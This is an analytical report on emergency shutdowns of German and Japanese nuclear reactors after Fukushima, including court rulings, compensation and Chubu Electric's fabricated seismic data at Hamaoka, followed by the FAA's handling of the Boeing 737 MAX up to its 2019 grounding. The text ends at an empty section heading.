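On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. On 15 March the German government decided to shut the country's oldest reactors, although nothing had gone wrong at any of them. In May the Japanese prime minister asked a utility to close the Hamaoka plant, and a year later no reactor in Japan was running. In both countries the head of government, not a safety regulator, made the first decision.

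### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany had been planning to close its reactors since 2001, when the government and the utilities agreed on how much more electricity each plant could produce. A 2002 law put the agreement into effect, according to the Federal Constitutional Court (2020). Chancellor Angela Merkel's government still accepted a phase-out but wanted it to happen later. In December 2010 it extended the plants' lives by raising those limits, according to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety.

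On 14 March 2011 Merkel suspended that extension for three months. The next day she announced the immediate shutdown of the seven reactors that had started operating in or before 1980. An eighth, Krümmel, was newer but already offline, and it also stayed shut. Only five of the eight were running at the time.

| Reactor | State | Operator | Before the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | Hesse | RWE | Running |
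| Biblis B | Hesse | RWE | Shut for maintenance |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | Baden-Württemberg | EnBW | Running |
| Philippsburg 1 | Baden-Württemberg | EnBW | Running |
| Isar 1 | Bavaria | E.ON | Running |
| Unterweser | Lower Saxony | E.ON | Running |
| Brunsbüttel | Schleswig-Holstein | Vattenfall | Offline since 2007 |
| Krümmel | Schleswig-Holstein | Vattenfall | Offline since 2009 |

Together they had a capacity of 8,336 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Billion-euro nuclear shutdown in Germany* (2011).

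German states supervise reactors on the federal government's behalf, so state ministries had to issue the shutdown orders, which they did under section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. That section lets a supervisor order measures, including a temporary stop to operation, against a condition that breaks the Act or a plant's licence, or from which radiation could endanger life, health or property. Nobody alleged that the plants had broken their licences, so the orders depended on the danger. The federal environment ministry argued that a suspicion of danger was enough, and that a suspicion existed whenever reasonable uncertainty meant that harm could not be completely ruled out.

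Almost any reactor would meet that test. The Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute that grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, rejected the argument. It said the orders were probably unlawful because even a suspicion of danger called for a thorough assessment, and no ministry had made one for any of the seven reactors.

Protesters and opposition parties were pressing hard for the plants to be closed, and Baden-Württemberg was due to hold an election on 27 March. OSW's *Germany’s reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, called the measures mainly a "PR trick" to calm the public before the vote. According to the minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, linked the decision to the coming elections, though he said the minutes were wrong. Merkel had said on 12 March that the government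 knew how safe German plants were. Her party lost Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens.

### What the safety review found

On 17 March, two days after the shutdown announcement, the Bundestag asked for independent experts to carry out a new risk analysis of every German plant, according to testimony by BREDL (2011), a US campaign group. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel that advises the federal environment ministry, took on the analysis. The owners examined their own plants, and the commission assessed the results using documents from the state regulators and expert organisations.

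The commission assessed how well each plant would cope with events more severe than it was designed for, such as a stronger earthquake, a higher flood or a longer loss of power. It also considered aircraft crashes, explosions and terrorist attacks. According to the environment ministry (BMUV 2012), the commission concluded on 16 May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. It also found weaknesses, including that some of the older reactors might not withstand an aircraft crash. Officials had known about that problem for years, and it was unrelated to the Fukushima accident.

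Germany's Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) graded the country's 17 reactors separately on each topic and found no consistent link between their results and their age, the criterion the government had used to choose which reactors to shut. The review had no single pass mark, although OSW's *Raport komisji eksperckiej ds. bezpieczeństwa reaktorów* (2011) reported that none of the reactors had passed and that the three oldest had done worst. According to the Umweltbundesamt's *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt*, the commission's 116-page report made no specific recommendation about permanently closing the seven oldest.

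Mohrbach (2011), writing in a nuclear trade journal, went further and argued that German plants had safeguards that would stop a similar event from becoming a severe accident, and that a repeat of Fukushima was practically impossible in Germany.

Merkel had also appointed an Ethics Commission to consider what risks society should accept. It recommended ending nuclear power within a decade, partly because less risky sources of electricity were available. The Bundestag adopted the phase-out law by a large majority on 30 June. When the law took effect on 6 August, the eight reactors lost their operating licences, according to the BMU's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*. This made their three-month halt permanent, and none of them had restarted in the meantime. The other nine reactors received fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

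### Why the Biblis orders failed in court

RWE obeyed Hesse's orders of 18 March 2011 on the Biblis reactors and then sued. It was the only utility to challenge the moratorium directly. On 27 February 2013 the state's higher administrative court ruled both orders unlawful.

The first fault was procedural. Wieland explains in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende* that Hesse's environment ministry had not given RWE the hearing that state law required. An authority can skip the hearing if waiting would be dangerous. But three days had passed between Merkel's announcement and the orders, and nobody had evidence that an accident at Biblis was imminent.

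The court also objected to the substance of the orders, finding that the ministry had exceeded its discretion, according to Power Magazine. The two faults were connected, because at a hearing the ministry would have had to explain what was dangerous about Biblis, and RWE could have answered. But the ministry had little to explain, since the federal government had made the decision before anyone reviewed the plant. An inquiry report by the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, covers the ministry's internal discussions under the heading that events in Japan were not directly transferable to Biblis.

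The NRC had also skipped a prior hearing in March 1979, but it could cite a specific calculation error at all five reactors, while Hesse had nothing comparable to present in court.

The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's appeal on 20 December 2013. The ruling exposed the states to claims for damages, and RWE sought €235 million from Hesse and the federal government. EnBW and E.ON also sued, but lost in 2016. DW's *EnBW loses damages case over nuclear moratorium* (2016) reports that a court in Bonn dismissed EnBW's claim because the company had not immediately challenged the shutdown in court. In Germany a lawsuit normally suspends an official order until the court decides, so a prompt challenge might have let EnBW keep its reactors running. A US reactor owner does not have this option when an NRC order takes effect immediately.

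### What Germany had to pay for

The largest payments resulted from the phase-out law, which parliament had passed properly, not from the unlawful moratorium. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, whose *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) found it "for the most part compatible" with the constitution. The court held that parliament could speed up the phase-out in response to Fukushima even without new findings about the risk of German plants.

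The court did find that the law violated the companies' property rights in two ways. It forced RWE and Vattenfall to close their plants before they could use all the electricity allowances they had received in 2002. It also made worthless the money some companies had spent on their plants because they trusted the December 2010 extension. The ruling covered spending from 8 December 2010 to 16 March 2011. Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to correct the law, according to the legal blog Sustainable Energy Law (2016).

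Germany's parliament passed an amendment in July 2018, but it never took effect because it depended on a formal decision or notice from the European Commission, which had sent only an informal letter. The Federal Constitutional Court told parliament in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that it still had to act. The court also objected to a rule that made companies try to sell their unused allowances before they could know what compensation they would get.

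In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay the four utilities about €2.4 billion in a settlement. Vattenfall received €1,425 million, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Most of the money was for unused allowances and the rest for wasted investment. In return the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's case before an international investment tribunal in Washington.

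Germany's last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, were due to close at the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies, the government let them run for three and a half more months, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

### A request to close Hamaoka

The Hamaoka plant stands on Japan's Pacific coast, above the boundary between two tectonic plates. Its owner, Chubu Electric, decided in 2008 to retire the two oldest reactors because strengthening them to meet revised earthquake standards would cost too much, according to CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group. Of the other three, two were running in May 2011 and one was shut down for inspection.

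On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu to shut the two running reactors at Hamaoka and not to restart a third until the plant was better protected against tsunamis. He cited an official estimate of an 87 per cent chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the region within 30 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Hamaoka asked to shut down* (2011). This reason was specific to Hamaoka, unlike Germany's age limit. But the forecast predated the Fukushima disaster, and the nuclear regulator had just accepted Chubu's emergency measures as adequate.

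At Kan's press conference, a reporter asked what the legal basis for the shutdown was and what he would do if Chubu refused. Kan answered that he was making a request, according to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Legal experts told the media that he had no authority to stop a plant, but SHINE's *Japan reactor shutdown decision delayed* described the request as "a virtual order".

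Chubu's board met on 7 May without reaching a decision, and agreed to the shutdown two days later. World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* reports that the company maintained the plant was already adequately protected. Chubu began shutting down the reactors on 13 May, even though this would strain the power supply in a region where Toyota, Honda and Suzuki had factories. The company had obvious reasons to comply, since it depended on the government for permits and refusing would have meant defying the prime minister two months after a nuclear disaster.

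The halt was fast because it did not require an order, but this left Chubu with no formal decision to challenge and no binding list of restart conditions. One Cabinet minister feared that other plants would stop "in a domino effect", according to the Asahi newspaper's *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*.

### How Japan's other reactors stopped

The minister was right that other plants would stop, although Kan did not ask their owners to shut them. Japanese law required every reactor to close for inspection about once every 13 months. Utilities also needed local leaders' consent to restart them, by custom if not by law. After Fukushima, reactors kept closing for inspection on schedule, but almost none reopened.

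In early July 2011 the industry ministry had nearly arranged a restart at Genkai, in southern Japan, and the local mayor had agreed. Kan's government then announced that reactors would have to pass stress tests before restarting, and the mayor withdrew his consent. In the first stage, utilities used computer models to estimate how far an earthquake or tsunami could exceed what a plant was designed to withstand before its fuel began to melt. This stage set no new safety standard, and the chairman of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission said it was not enough to establish that a plant was safe. A second, broader stage was to cover every plant.

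Japan's last running reactor, Tomari 3 in Hokkaido, closed for inspection on 5 May 2012. The country's 54 reactors had supplied about 30 per cent of its electricity before the Fukushima accident. As with the US licensing pause after Three Mile Island, no single order imposed the stoppage, so it could not be ended by lifting one.

Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, approved the restart of two reactors at Ohi, in western Japan, to avoid summer power shortages. They started in July 2012, despite large protests in Tokyo, and ran until September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

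### Whether the danger had changed

Critics of the shutdowns point out that neither Germany's reactors nor Japan's Hamaoka plant became more dangerous on 11 March 2011. Germany does not face earthquakes and tsunamis as large as those that struck Japan that day. In the critics' view, both governments acted on public fear and harmed their citizens. Economists have since linked the loss of nuclear power in both countries to extra deaths and higher electricity prices.

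Supporters can answer that a disaster may reveal a risk that already existed. Fukushima's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that struck was more than twice as high. In 2008 the company's engineers had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. TEPCO asked for more research instead of building defences, and the regulator did not make it act. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "man-made" and found that the regulators had put the industry's interests ahead of public safety.

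This gave people good reason to doubt the safety of other Japanese plants, because the same agency had approved them. Doubt was strongest at Hamaoka, which faced a similar hazard. German plants had different regulators and were much less exposed to earthquakes and floods. Still, Fukushima showed that one event can disable several safety systems at once, and that experts can badly misjudge how likely such an event is. That was a good reason to review German plants, but a weak one for shutting seven of them before the review began.

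German courts ruled that parliament could decide the country should no longer accept the risk of nuclear power, whether or not that risk had grown, but that a ministry using emergency powers had to show that a particular plant might be dangerous.

### Japan's new regulator and its rules

Japan's old nuclear regulator had been part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 Japan replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent five-member commission. Under a new law, the NRA could apply its latest standards to existing plants and order any that did not meet them to shut down.

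The NRA's new rules took effect on 8 July 2013. Before restarting, the owner of each plant had to:

- recalculate the strongest earthquake and tsunami that the plant might face, and strengthen it to match;
- show that no active fault ran under its important buildings, meaning in general one that had moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years;
- protect the plant against volcanoes, tornadoes and fires;
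- add backup power, cooling and other equipment to limit the damage if the core began to melt.

Owners also had to build a separate control centre for use in a terrorist attack, but had extra years to do it. The NRA enforced the deadline in 2020, when Kyushu Electric had to shut both reactors at its Sendai plant because their centres were not ready.

Sendai 1 became the first reactor to restart under the new rules in August 2015. The reviews were slow partly because the NRA and the utilities argued for years about earthquakes and faults. In November 2024 the NRA rejected an application for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The owner had earlier rewritten geological data it gave the NRA.

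### Courts that stopped approved reactors

Courts could halt a reactor even after the NRA had approved it. Residents could ask a judge for a provisional injunction on the ground that a plant threatened their lives and health. Such an injunction took effect at once, even if the utility appealed.

| Date | Court | Reactors | Effect | End of the injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Fukui District Court | Takahama 3 and 4 | Prevented a restart | The same court lifted it in December 2015 |
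| March 2016 | Otsu District Court | Takahama 3 and 4 | Stopped Unit 3 while it was running; Unit 4 was already offline | Osaka High Court lifted it in March 2017 |
| December 2017 | Hiroshima High Court | Ikata 3 | Prevented a restart because of a volcano about 130 kilometres away | The same court lifted it in September 2018 |
| January 2020 | Hiroshima High Court | Ikata 3 | Prevented a restart because of doubts about a nearby fault and the volcano | The same court lifted it in March 2021 |

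The Otsu ruling was the first in Japan to shut an operating reactor. Takahama's owner, Kansai Electric, had met the NRA's standards, but the judge thought it had not adequately explained why the plant was safe. He questioned its preparations for earthquakes and tsunamis, and the plans for evacuating residents, which the NRA does not review. The Fukui judge had ruled in 2015 that the NRA's standards themselves were too lax. He noted that earthquakes had exceeded the design assumptions at Japanese nuclear plants five times in ten years.

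The judges disagreed mainly about how far to trust the regulator. In Otsu the company had to persuade the court that the plant was safe. The Osaka High Court held that a company could rely on the NRA's approval unless the standards or the review were unreasonable. This approach leaves technical judgments to specialists, but it offers little protection if the specialists have relied on false information.

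### The slow return of nuclear power

By September 2026, 15 Japanese reactors had restarted and 17 were at some stage of the restart review, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The government had come to favor restarts. Its February 2025 energy plan called for making "maximum use" of nuclear power, and a 2023 law let owners exclude time lost to the reviews and court orders from a reactor's 60-year operating limit.

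The most prominent restart was at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. The NRA approved two of its seven reactors in 2017, but in 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of serious security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023. TEPCO then needed the prefectural governor's support, which it received in late 2025.

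Unit 6 started on 21 January 2026 but stopped within hours after an alarm sounded, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response*. TEPCO restarted it on 9 February, but a small electrical leak from the generator caused another delay. Dalton (2026) reported in *Japan’s Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline* that the reactor returned to commercial operation on 16 April, after more than 14 years offline. TEPCO planned to restart Unit 7 by 2030.

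### Hamaoka's earthquake data

Chubu spent years preparing Hamaoka to reopen. It built a 22-metre sea wall and applied to the NRA in 2014 and 2015 for approval of Units 3 and 4. In 2023 the NRA broadly accepted its estimate of the strongest shaking the plant could face. In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that the company had fabricated the data behind that estimate.

Computer models of an earthquake produce many possible patterns of shaking, called seismic waves, from the same basic assumptions. Chubu told the NRA that for each case it generated 20 waves under different calculation conditions and used the one closest to the average. Its employees actually chose the wave they wanted first, then picked 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). For example, if 1,000 waves had an average strength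 of 100, someone could choose a wave of 80, add 19 others between 70 and 90, and present 80 as typical. Chubu had a contractor select from more than 1,000 waves, and in some cases nearly 30,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Chubu announced the problem on 5 January 2026, and the NRA halted its review. An outside committee of lawyers reported in September that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other misconduct. It could not judge the other 17 because there were too few records. The committee found that the manipulation had begun by 2012 at the latest, and that staff felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. NRA staff also found that Chubu had rewritten data in 69 of the cases after their inquiry began.

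Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company said it would withdraw both applications. On 26 November it submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced action against seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). As of early December the NRA had not announced a penalty. It had discussed in January whether to revoke the plant's permit, and its staff had reportedly rated the case at the most serious of four levels (张, 2026, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, Xinhua).

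The fraud supports Kan's distrust of the assurances about Hamaoka, though he could not have known of it in 2011. It may have started before his request. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) quotes a source who traced it to efforts to restart Unit 5 after an August 2009 earthquake whose shaking partly exceeded the reactor's design limits. The fraud removes much of the evidence that the reactors would have survived a large earthquake, though it doesn't prove that they would have failed.

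It also exposed a weakness in the new regulator, which had accepted the manipulated estimate and learned of the fraud only from a tip. On 24 November 2026 an opposition member of parliament, Kotaro Tatsumi, asked the NRA to run its own seismic analyses to prevent similar fraud. The NRA declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026), an article in his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

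## How the Boeing 737 MAX came to be grounded, 2018–2019

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA identified this hazard within days of the first crash but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, by which time almost every other aviation regulator had done so.

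### How MCAS worked

A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose more likely to rise when this angle was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

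The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down as though the aircraft were close to stalling. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Flaps are panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, so the danger began soon after take-off, when the crew retracted them.

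Boeing's engineers described the sequence to an internal safety board in November 2018, in slides that appear in a hearing record from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so one full movement took about nine seconds. The pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but not by pulling back on the column. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again. If the pilot reversed only part of each movement, the stabiliser could eventually push the nose down harder than the column could pull it up.

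The Lion Air pilots counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before crashing 13 minutes after take-off. At the same time, the false reading that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake and disrupted the speed and altitude displays. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. In 2016, Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One of Boeing's main aims for the MAX was for pilots to fly it without needing simulator training.

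### The directive of November 2018

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the sensor fault on 6 November. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day, warning that a falsely high reading from a single sensor could make the aircraft repeatedly push its nose down, lose a lot of height and possibly hit the ground.

The FAA directed pilots to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser if the stabiliser moved by itself and they noticed any of nine listed signs. The checklist ended with turning off the stabiliser's powered controls using two switches. The directive required no changes to the aircraft and no training on MCAS. One of the nine signs, an alert that the two angle sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet because of a software error. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

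Neither the bulletin nor the directive named MCAS. FAA staff had mentioned it in a draft, but the agency removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in August 2019, later defended this decision. He wrote that pilots could not look up MCAS in their manuals, so the name might confuse them in an emergency. He also wrote that recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more than working out its cause. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that leaving MCAS out was a mistake. She argued that an MCAS failure looked very different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so crews who did not understand MCAS would take longer to diagnose it.

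Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked about it. On 27 November its officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official said that Boeing had designed MCAS on the basis that a trained pilot was part of the system, and estimated that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

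### The risk analysis of December 2018

On 3 December the FAA completed an estimate of how many fatal accidents MCAS would cause if Boeing never fixed it and pilots had only the directive to rely on. It used a standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology.

| Input or result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Crews who would fail to respond correctly | 1 in 100 |
| Expected size of the MAX fleet | 4,800 aircraft |
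| Life of the fleet | 30 years (House committee) or about 45 years (Marco Eagle) |
| Projected fatal accidents | 15.4 |
| Projected deaths, including some on the ground | About 2,900 |

Crews had to respond within 10 seconds to count as successful, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The two figures for the fleet's lifespan come from different accounts of the same analysis, and the longer one is from Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

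Over 30 years, 15.4 accidents is 0.51 a year, or one about every two years. Over 45 years it is 0.34 a year, or one about every three. Those are averages for a fleet of 4,800, and only about 240 aircraft were in service when the Lion Air jet crashed. A rate per aircraft gives a better idea of the near-term risk:

15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.00011 fatal accidents per aircraft per year

With a 45-year life, the result is about 0.00007. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387, so on average a little over 300 were flying. At these rates, the chance of another MCAS crash in those 19 weeks was about 1 per cent. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and Boeing assumed that 560 aircraft would be in service before then. Even if all 560 had flown from early December to the end of July, the chance would have been only about 3 or 4 per cent.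 This calculation is rough because it assumes that every aircraft is equally at risk throughout its life.

On 11 December the FAA's Corrective Action Review Board, which decides how to deal with unsafe conditions, considered the analysis. The board recorded the risk to the fleet as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the new software. The FAA was relying on a small fleet, a short wait and a warning to pilots, rather than deciding to accept 15 crashes.

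### How good the inputs were

The result depended heavily on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. If every crew that failed crashed, the projected 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 sensor failures over the life of the fleet. Had the FAA assumed that 10 crews in 100 would fail, it would have projected 154 crashes, and the chance of a crash in those 19 weeks would have been about 10 per cent.

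There was already evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed four seconds for a pilot to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA. The FAA therefore cannot be blamed for ignoring this result, but it did know that the Lion Air crew had failed to regain control and that several simultaneous warnings had confused them.

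The FAA later accepted part of this criticism. In written answers to the committee, it said that the assumptions about crew response used in certifying the MAX had not allowed for the full range of pilot experience worldwide.

It was also unclear how long the wait would be. In November Boeing had suggested about six weeks. By March the software was still unfinished, and the FAA planned to make it mandatory in April. Meanwhile, Boeing and the FAA were discussing how much training pilots would need for the revised system. On 30 January Boeing proposed that pilots need only read about it, and maintained that the differences MCAS made between the MAX and the older 737 did not affect flight safety. On 1 March the FAA expressed doubt that reading would be enough, but agreed to test the proposal in simulators on 13 March.

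### The committee's criticism and the FAA's reply

The House committee released the risk analysis at a hearing on 11 December 2019. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX as soon as it had the result. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. The projected accident rate was much worse than Boeing or the FAA had publicly suggested, according to Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019).

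Dickson replied that the FAA had thought its November directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). He said elsewhere that the agency had used the analysis to decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS, FlightGlobal reported. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own risk analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions.

Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. The committee considered this misleading, because he later wrote that the agency had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. He added that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided that Boeing must change the design. Investigators took a year to finish their report on the crash, but the FAA can ground an aircraft without a full account of an accident. It only needs to find an unsafe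 condition, and it had found one by 7 November.

Senior officials apparently took little part in the decision. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. He did not regard the reliance on one sensor as a serious warning sign, because the cockpit design assumed that pilots would intervene. On 14 February 2019, he and other FAA officials had described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". The FAA would not tell the committee which other FAA leaders had known about the analysis.

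The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the National Academy of Sciences also criticized the FAA's risk method, finding that the agency lacked training and expertise in using it, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

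DeFazio's criticism is strongest on the quality of the estimate. The FAA let a growing fleet with a known fault carry passengers, relying mainly on an untested assumption about how frightened crews would behave. But the figure of 15 crashes makes the immediate danger sound greater than the FAA had calculated, because nobody intended to leave MCAS unchanged for 30 years.

### From the second crash to the grounding

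The Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed on the morning of Sunday 10 March, six minutes after take-off. Airlines around the world were then flying 387 MAX aircraft, 74 of them in the United States.

On 11 March 2019, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX. The FAA sent foreign regulators a notice that the aircraft remained airworthy. The agency acknowledged that people were drawing comparisons with the Lion Air crash, but said it had no data to support any conclusions.

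By Tuesday 12 March, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia had also grounded the MAX, and the European Union had suspended MAX flights across the bloc. At 6.10 that evening in Washington, the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave it no basis for a grounding. He added that no other regulator had given the FAA data that would justify one.

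Refined satellite tracking of the Ethiopian flight and a flap mechanism that investigators had found in the wreckage changed the FAA's position on Wednesday 13 March. Bahrami told the committee's staff that Boeing arranged an urgent call that morning and showed him the flight paths of the two aircraft overlaid, which looked alike. The flap mechanism was in the retracted position, and MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted. Bahrami said he then walked to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet".

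This evidence made a common cause much more plausible but did not prove it. The flaps showed that MCAS could have been active, and the tracking data showed that the aircraft had moved in similar ways. Nobody at the FAA had yet seen data from the Ethiopian jet's flight recorders. Ethiopian officials were reportedly reluctant to let Americans analyse them because the aircraft was American-made (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*).

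Canada banned the MAX earlier that day based on the same satellite data. President Donald Trump announced the US grounding at about 2.30 p.m., and the FAA published a statement at 3 p.m. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again with passengers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) said the halt would last while investigators continued their work, including examining the recorders. It lasted much longer because the FAA eventually required new software, revised pilot procedures and changes to the wiring.

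### Data or precaution

The regulators disagreed over how much evidence they needed before they acted.

| Regulator | Order | Evidence about the second crash | What it treated as sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | A second new MAX had crashed soon after take-off | The resemblance between the crashes |
| European regulators | 12 March | Much the same | The resemblance between the crashes |
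| Canada | 13 March | Satellite tracking | Data suggesting that the two flights had behaved alike |
| FAA | 13 March | Satellite tracking and the flap mechanism | Tracking data and physical evidence of a possible shared cause |

The Chinese and European regulators grounded the 737 MAX as a precaution until someone could show that the crashes were unrelated or that the aircraft was safe. The FAA, which calls itself "data-driven", waited for evidence that the crashes were linked before grounding it.

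There is a reasonable case for the FAA's approach. Early reports of a crash are often wrong, and two accidents that look similar can have different causes. A regulator that grounds an aircraft without knowing what is wrong with it may also struggle to decide when to let it fly again. Regulators disagreed about this in 1979, when European authorities returned their DC-10s to service before the FAA lifted its own grounding.

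But the FAA had more evidence than a superficial resemblance. It knew of a specific, unrepaired fault that could make a MAX dive soon after take-off, and its own staff had estimated the danger three months earlier. The FAA had asked for more proof than the Chinese and European regulators, even though it probably knew more about why the aircraft might be unsafe.

The absence of "systemic" problems was also not very reassuring. The inputs to the December analysis imply that a given aircraft would have this kind of sensor failure about once in 90 to 140 years of service. US airlines had 74 MAX aircraft, none of which had been in service for two years, so the whole fleet might well have flown all that time without a single such failure.

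The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in April 2023 that some of the FAA's own engineers had wanted to ground the MAX soon after the second crash. The Associated Press (2023) wrote that senior officials had overruled the engineers, but AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* described the officials as waiting for better data, without overriding any internal recommendation. In both accounts, officials heard the suggestion and kept the aircraft flying.

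One engineer had drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the level in the relevant FAA standard, according to Airliner Watch (2023). The engineer did not finish it, and managers did not review it, because the agency lacked detailed flight data. In 2019 the FAA told FlightGlobal that a risk analysis completed on 12 March supported its decision to ground the MAX. If this was the same analysis, the two accounts conflict over whether it was completed. If the FAA's account is right, the agency finished an analysis supporting a grounding on the same day Elwell said there was no basis for one.

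The inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process for assessing risk after an accident, HSToday reported, but he also found its procedures for grounding aircraft outdated, according to Flying. An agency that waits for detailed flight data before completing a risk estimate will tend to be slow in the first days after a crash, when such data is scarce.

### Boeing, Congress and the president

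Members of Congress called for a grounding on 12 and 13 March, and Trump also expressed misgivings, according to AIN. Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that a government shutdown earlier that year might have delayed the FAA's work on the new software. Boeing had lost more than $30 billion in market value since the crash.

On 13 March Boeing recommended that the FAA suspend the entire world fleet, "out of an abundance of caution" and to reassure passengers, though it said it still had "full confidence" in the MAX. By then American, Southwest and United were almost the only airlines still flying the aircraft.

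Trump spoke as though the decision had been his. "I didn't want to make this decision today," he said, adding that he thought the halt was important "psychologically and in a lot of other ways". According to Broderick, Elwell told reporters that the FAA had made the decision. Bahrami's account of the morning call supports Elwell, though he gave it nine months later and could not remember who had been in the room with him. Political pressure may well have affected the timing and the announcement. The FAA also had new evidence that day and based its emergency order on it, without mentioning public confidence.

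The FAA's order also barred foreign-registered MAX aircraft from flying in US territory. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit had ruled against a similar ban on foreign DC-10s, which the governments of the countries where they were registered had considered safe to fly. The FAA faced no such conflict in 2019, because the other governments had already grounded the MAX.

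## Returning the 737 MAX to service, 2019–2023

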